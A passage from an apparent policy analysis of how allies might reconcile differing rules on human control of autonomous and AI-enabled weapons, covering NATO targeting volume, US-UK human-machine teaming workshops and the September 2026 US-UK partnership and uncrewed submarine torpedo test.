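The governments have some room to compromise because many of their differences are matters of policy, which a government can adjust for one operation much more easily than it can change a treaty. An article in The Cove, an Australian Army publication, finds three policy formulations on human control among Australia's coalition partners, all resting on "one legal substrate". That is roughly right, although the United States, unlike most of its allies, has not ratified Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions.

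### What it costs to let the strictest ally decide

In *Redesigning NATO's Targeting Enterprise for Peer Conflict*, Hart (2025) wants NATO to move in nearly the opposite direction. Hart, a retired British air vice-marshal affiliated with the software company Oracle, argues that NATO cannot strike the hundreds of targets a day that a war with an equal opponent would require. Hart wants governments to delegate authority in advance and let AI turn data into targets at machine speed. Oracle sells the kind of computing this would need, but Tollast and colleagues agree that in a large war mid-level and even junior commanders would have to make most of the decisions.

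The number of targets is the easier problem. Tollast and colleagues report that one European general wants to identify 3,000 targets a day. If a person spent four minutes reviewing each one, a day's targets would take 200 hours, or 25 people working eight-hour shifts. Targets would not arrive evenly, and the reviewers would need training and authority, but an alliance of 32 countries could provide enough reviewers.

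Extra staff do not help with the launcher, however, because 100 reviewers would have the same 50 seconds as one. If the strictest rule delays the strike by a minute, the launcher's rockets will land on allied troops, possibly from a country that would have allowed the strike.

The default also becomes stricter as more allies join. If each ally's rules would allow a fraction *p* of proposed strikes, and their objections were unrelated, then

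share of strikes that all *n* allies allow = *p*ⁿ

If ten allies would each allow 95 percent of strikes and their objections were independent, all ten would allow only 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. In practice allies would often object to the same strikes, so the share would be higher. But a permissive country that loses many strikes to its allies' objections may leave the network and fight alone. That would be worse for everyone, including civilians, because separate forces are more likely to miss one another's warnings or waste scarce weapons on the same target.

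Some advocates of firm limits make exceptions for defensive systems. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the American advocacy group ARI, asks Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous system uses lethal force. It would exempt time-critical defensive systems and let operational commanders obtain waivers. Five seconds is enough time to notice an obvious error, but not to investigate whether a suspicious lorry is a valid target.

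A sensible compromise would be to apply the strictest rule to planned strikes and other targets that will still be there in ten minutes, and to agree on a narrow common rule for self-defence. Allies could probably accept automatic fire against missiles already in flight. A launcher still on the ground is a harder case, because it is dangerous but there may be people in a building beside it. Officers should debate such cases in exercises, so rehearsal is perhaps the most useful part of Oktenli's proposal.

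Thresholds will also change during a war. One British official told Tollast and colleagues that people now see the damage from a strike on social media at once and demand answers from ministers. Ministers may respond by tightening the rules just as commanders want them loosened. A threshold declared before the war could soon be out of date, so allies would need a quick way to tell one another about changes.

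The rule a country declares must also match what its engineers build. British policy requires context-appropriate human involvement, but slides from the Ministry of Defence's targeting organisation in March 2026 listed "automation by default, human by exception" as a principle. The two can be compatible if the exceptions are broad enough, but an ally that read only the policy might still expect a British system to involve people more often than it does.

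### What the US-UK workshops recommended

Britain and the United States had already considered how to develop human-machine teams in parallel. *Leveraging Human–Machine Teaming* (Kaushal, Lynch and colleagues, 2024) reports on a project by RUSI and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American non-profit. Experts and practitioners attended three workshops, each held simultaneously in London and Washington. In November 2022 they identified existing capabilities and those that forces could realistically field by 2030. In December they refined the list and discussed what forces would need to adopt these capabilities, and in February 2023 they discussed how to put the ideas into practice.

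Like Robert Work, the study separates human-machine collaboration, which is mainly about decisions, from human-machine teaming, which is about complex tasks in the physical world. It adds that in teaming, the person and the machine each change what the other does. For example, an operator limits where a drone may fly, the drone classifies a vehicle by itself, and the operator changes the plan in response. An artillery gun, by contrast, is a tool because it produces no information or behaviour of its own that its crew must take into account.

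This definition is more useful than the one implied in Britain's 2018 concept note because a team can meet it and still perform badly. It also excludes full autonomy, in which people do nothing after designing and starting the system. If no person took part in the strike on the launcher, from drone to munition, it would not count as teaming under this definition, even though three allies worked together to make it possible.

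Kaushal and colleagues revive the American language of an offset but drop the assumption that the West can rely on better technology, as it could against the Soviet Union. The West may not have that lead over China, so its advantage has to come from how well its forces use their machines. Kaushal and colleagues think Britain and the United States have an edge because both trust junior personnel to adapt.

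For both forces, they recommend concentrating on five areas:

- software for sensing, analysis, planning and decisions
- cheaper machines for surveillance and attack
- uncrewed resupply
- deception
- predicting when equipment will need repair

The first phase would cover command and surveillance, where machines add to existing equipment. Lethal, expendable machines would come in a second phase because they are politically harder. Officials should also accept in advance that a certain share of projects will fail, and stop punishing managers for taking reasonable risks. At the time, even flying a drone at a testing ground such as Salisbury Plain required an elaborate permissions process.

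These are sensible recommendations, but they rest on workshops, interviews and existing literature, not on trials.

Kaushal and colleagues want to keep meaningful human control while varying the degree of autonomy by mission. They also want the two countries to design systems that work with allies' equipment, tell companies early which partners will take part, and deal with differences in how they classify secrets. They suggest experimenting with suspending regulations that get in the way. Their interoperability proposals are about equipment, information and procurement, which supports Oktenli's complaint. If officials do suspend regulations, they should make clear that national rules on human control still apply.

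### The US-UK partnership of September 2026

On 22 September 2026 the British government announced work on a new partnership with the United States on AI and autonomy. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister drives global work on artificial intelligence at UNGA* (2026), Britain's Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce will work with the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office to speed up delivery of "trusted, interoperable capabilities" and help Britain protect critical infrastructure, from sea lanes to airspace.

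Those terms do not address human control. They do not set a common threshold or establish whose rule would apply to a system that both countries use. Stan (2026) reports in *'Rise to this moment'* that Andy Burnham, the prime minister, gave no further detail about the partnership in a speech to the United Nations that evening. The announcement only launched the work, so a later agreement could still cover human control.

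Britain's partnership with Ukraine, announced a month earlier, at least mentions responsible use. In the UK government's *Joint Declaration of Intent*, the two leaders refer to the "safe, responsible, and operationally decisive application" of defence AI. This wording would not settle a dispute over a particular strike either, but officials can cite it when they negotiate the details.

British teams using the new systems must follow JSP 936, and American teams must follow Directive 3000.09, but no agreement covers operations in which a British sensor guides an American weapon, or the reverse.

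The government announced the partnership and a joint weapons test at the same time. The week before, the two countries had fired a heavyweight torpedo in British waters from Excalibur, a 12-metre uncrewed submarine built in Plymouth. The United States and Australia had developed the torpedo together. Neither Britain nor the United States had launched a torpedo from an uncrewed undersea vessel before.

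People could decide on the shot before a planned test, but in a war a boat like this might wait for days where radio signals cannot reach it. If it carried an ally's torpedo and attacked a ship that a third country had reported, the three governments would need to have agreed on its targets and limits before it left port.

The partnership would be a good place to try Oktenli's remedy, because only two countries would have to agree and both have written policies to start from. The hardest part might be agreeing on a common procedure for halting any allied machine. Cole and Wilkinson report "kill switch" anxieties in Westminster, where some policymakers fear deeper dependence on an ally they do not fully trust. An American officer who could halt a British boat might prevent a disastrous attack, but could also disable the boat when Britain needed it. A command that called off one attack and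 left Britain in control of the boat would be easier to accept than one that shut the boat down.
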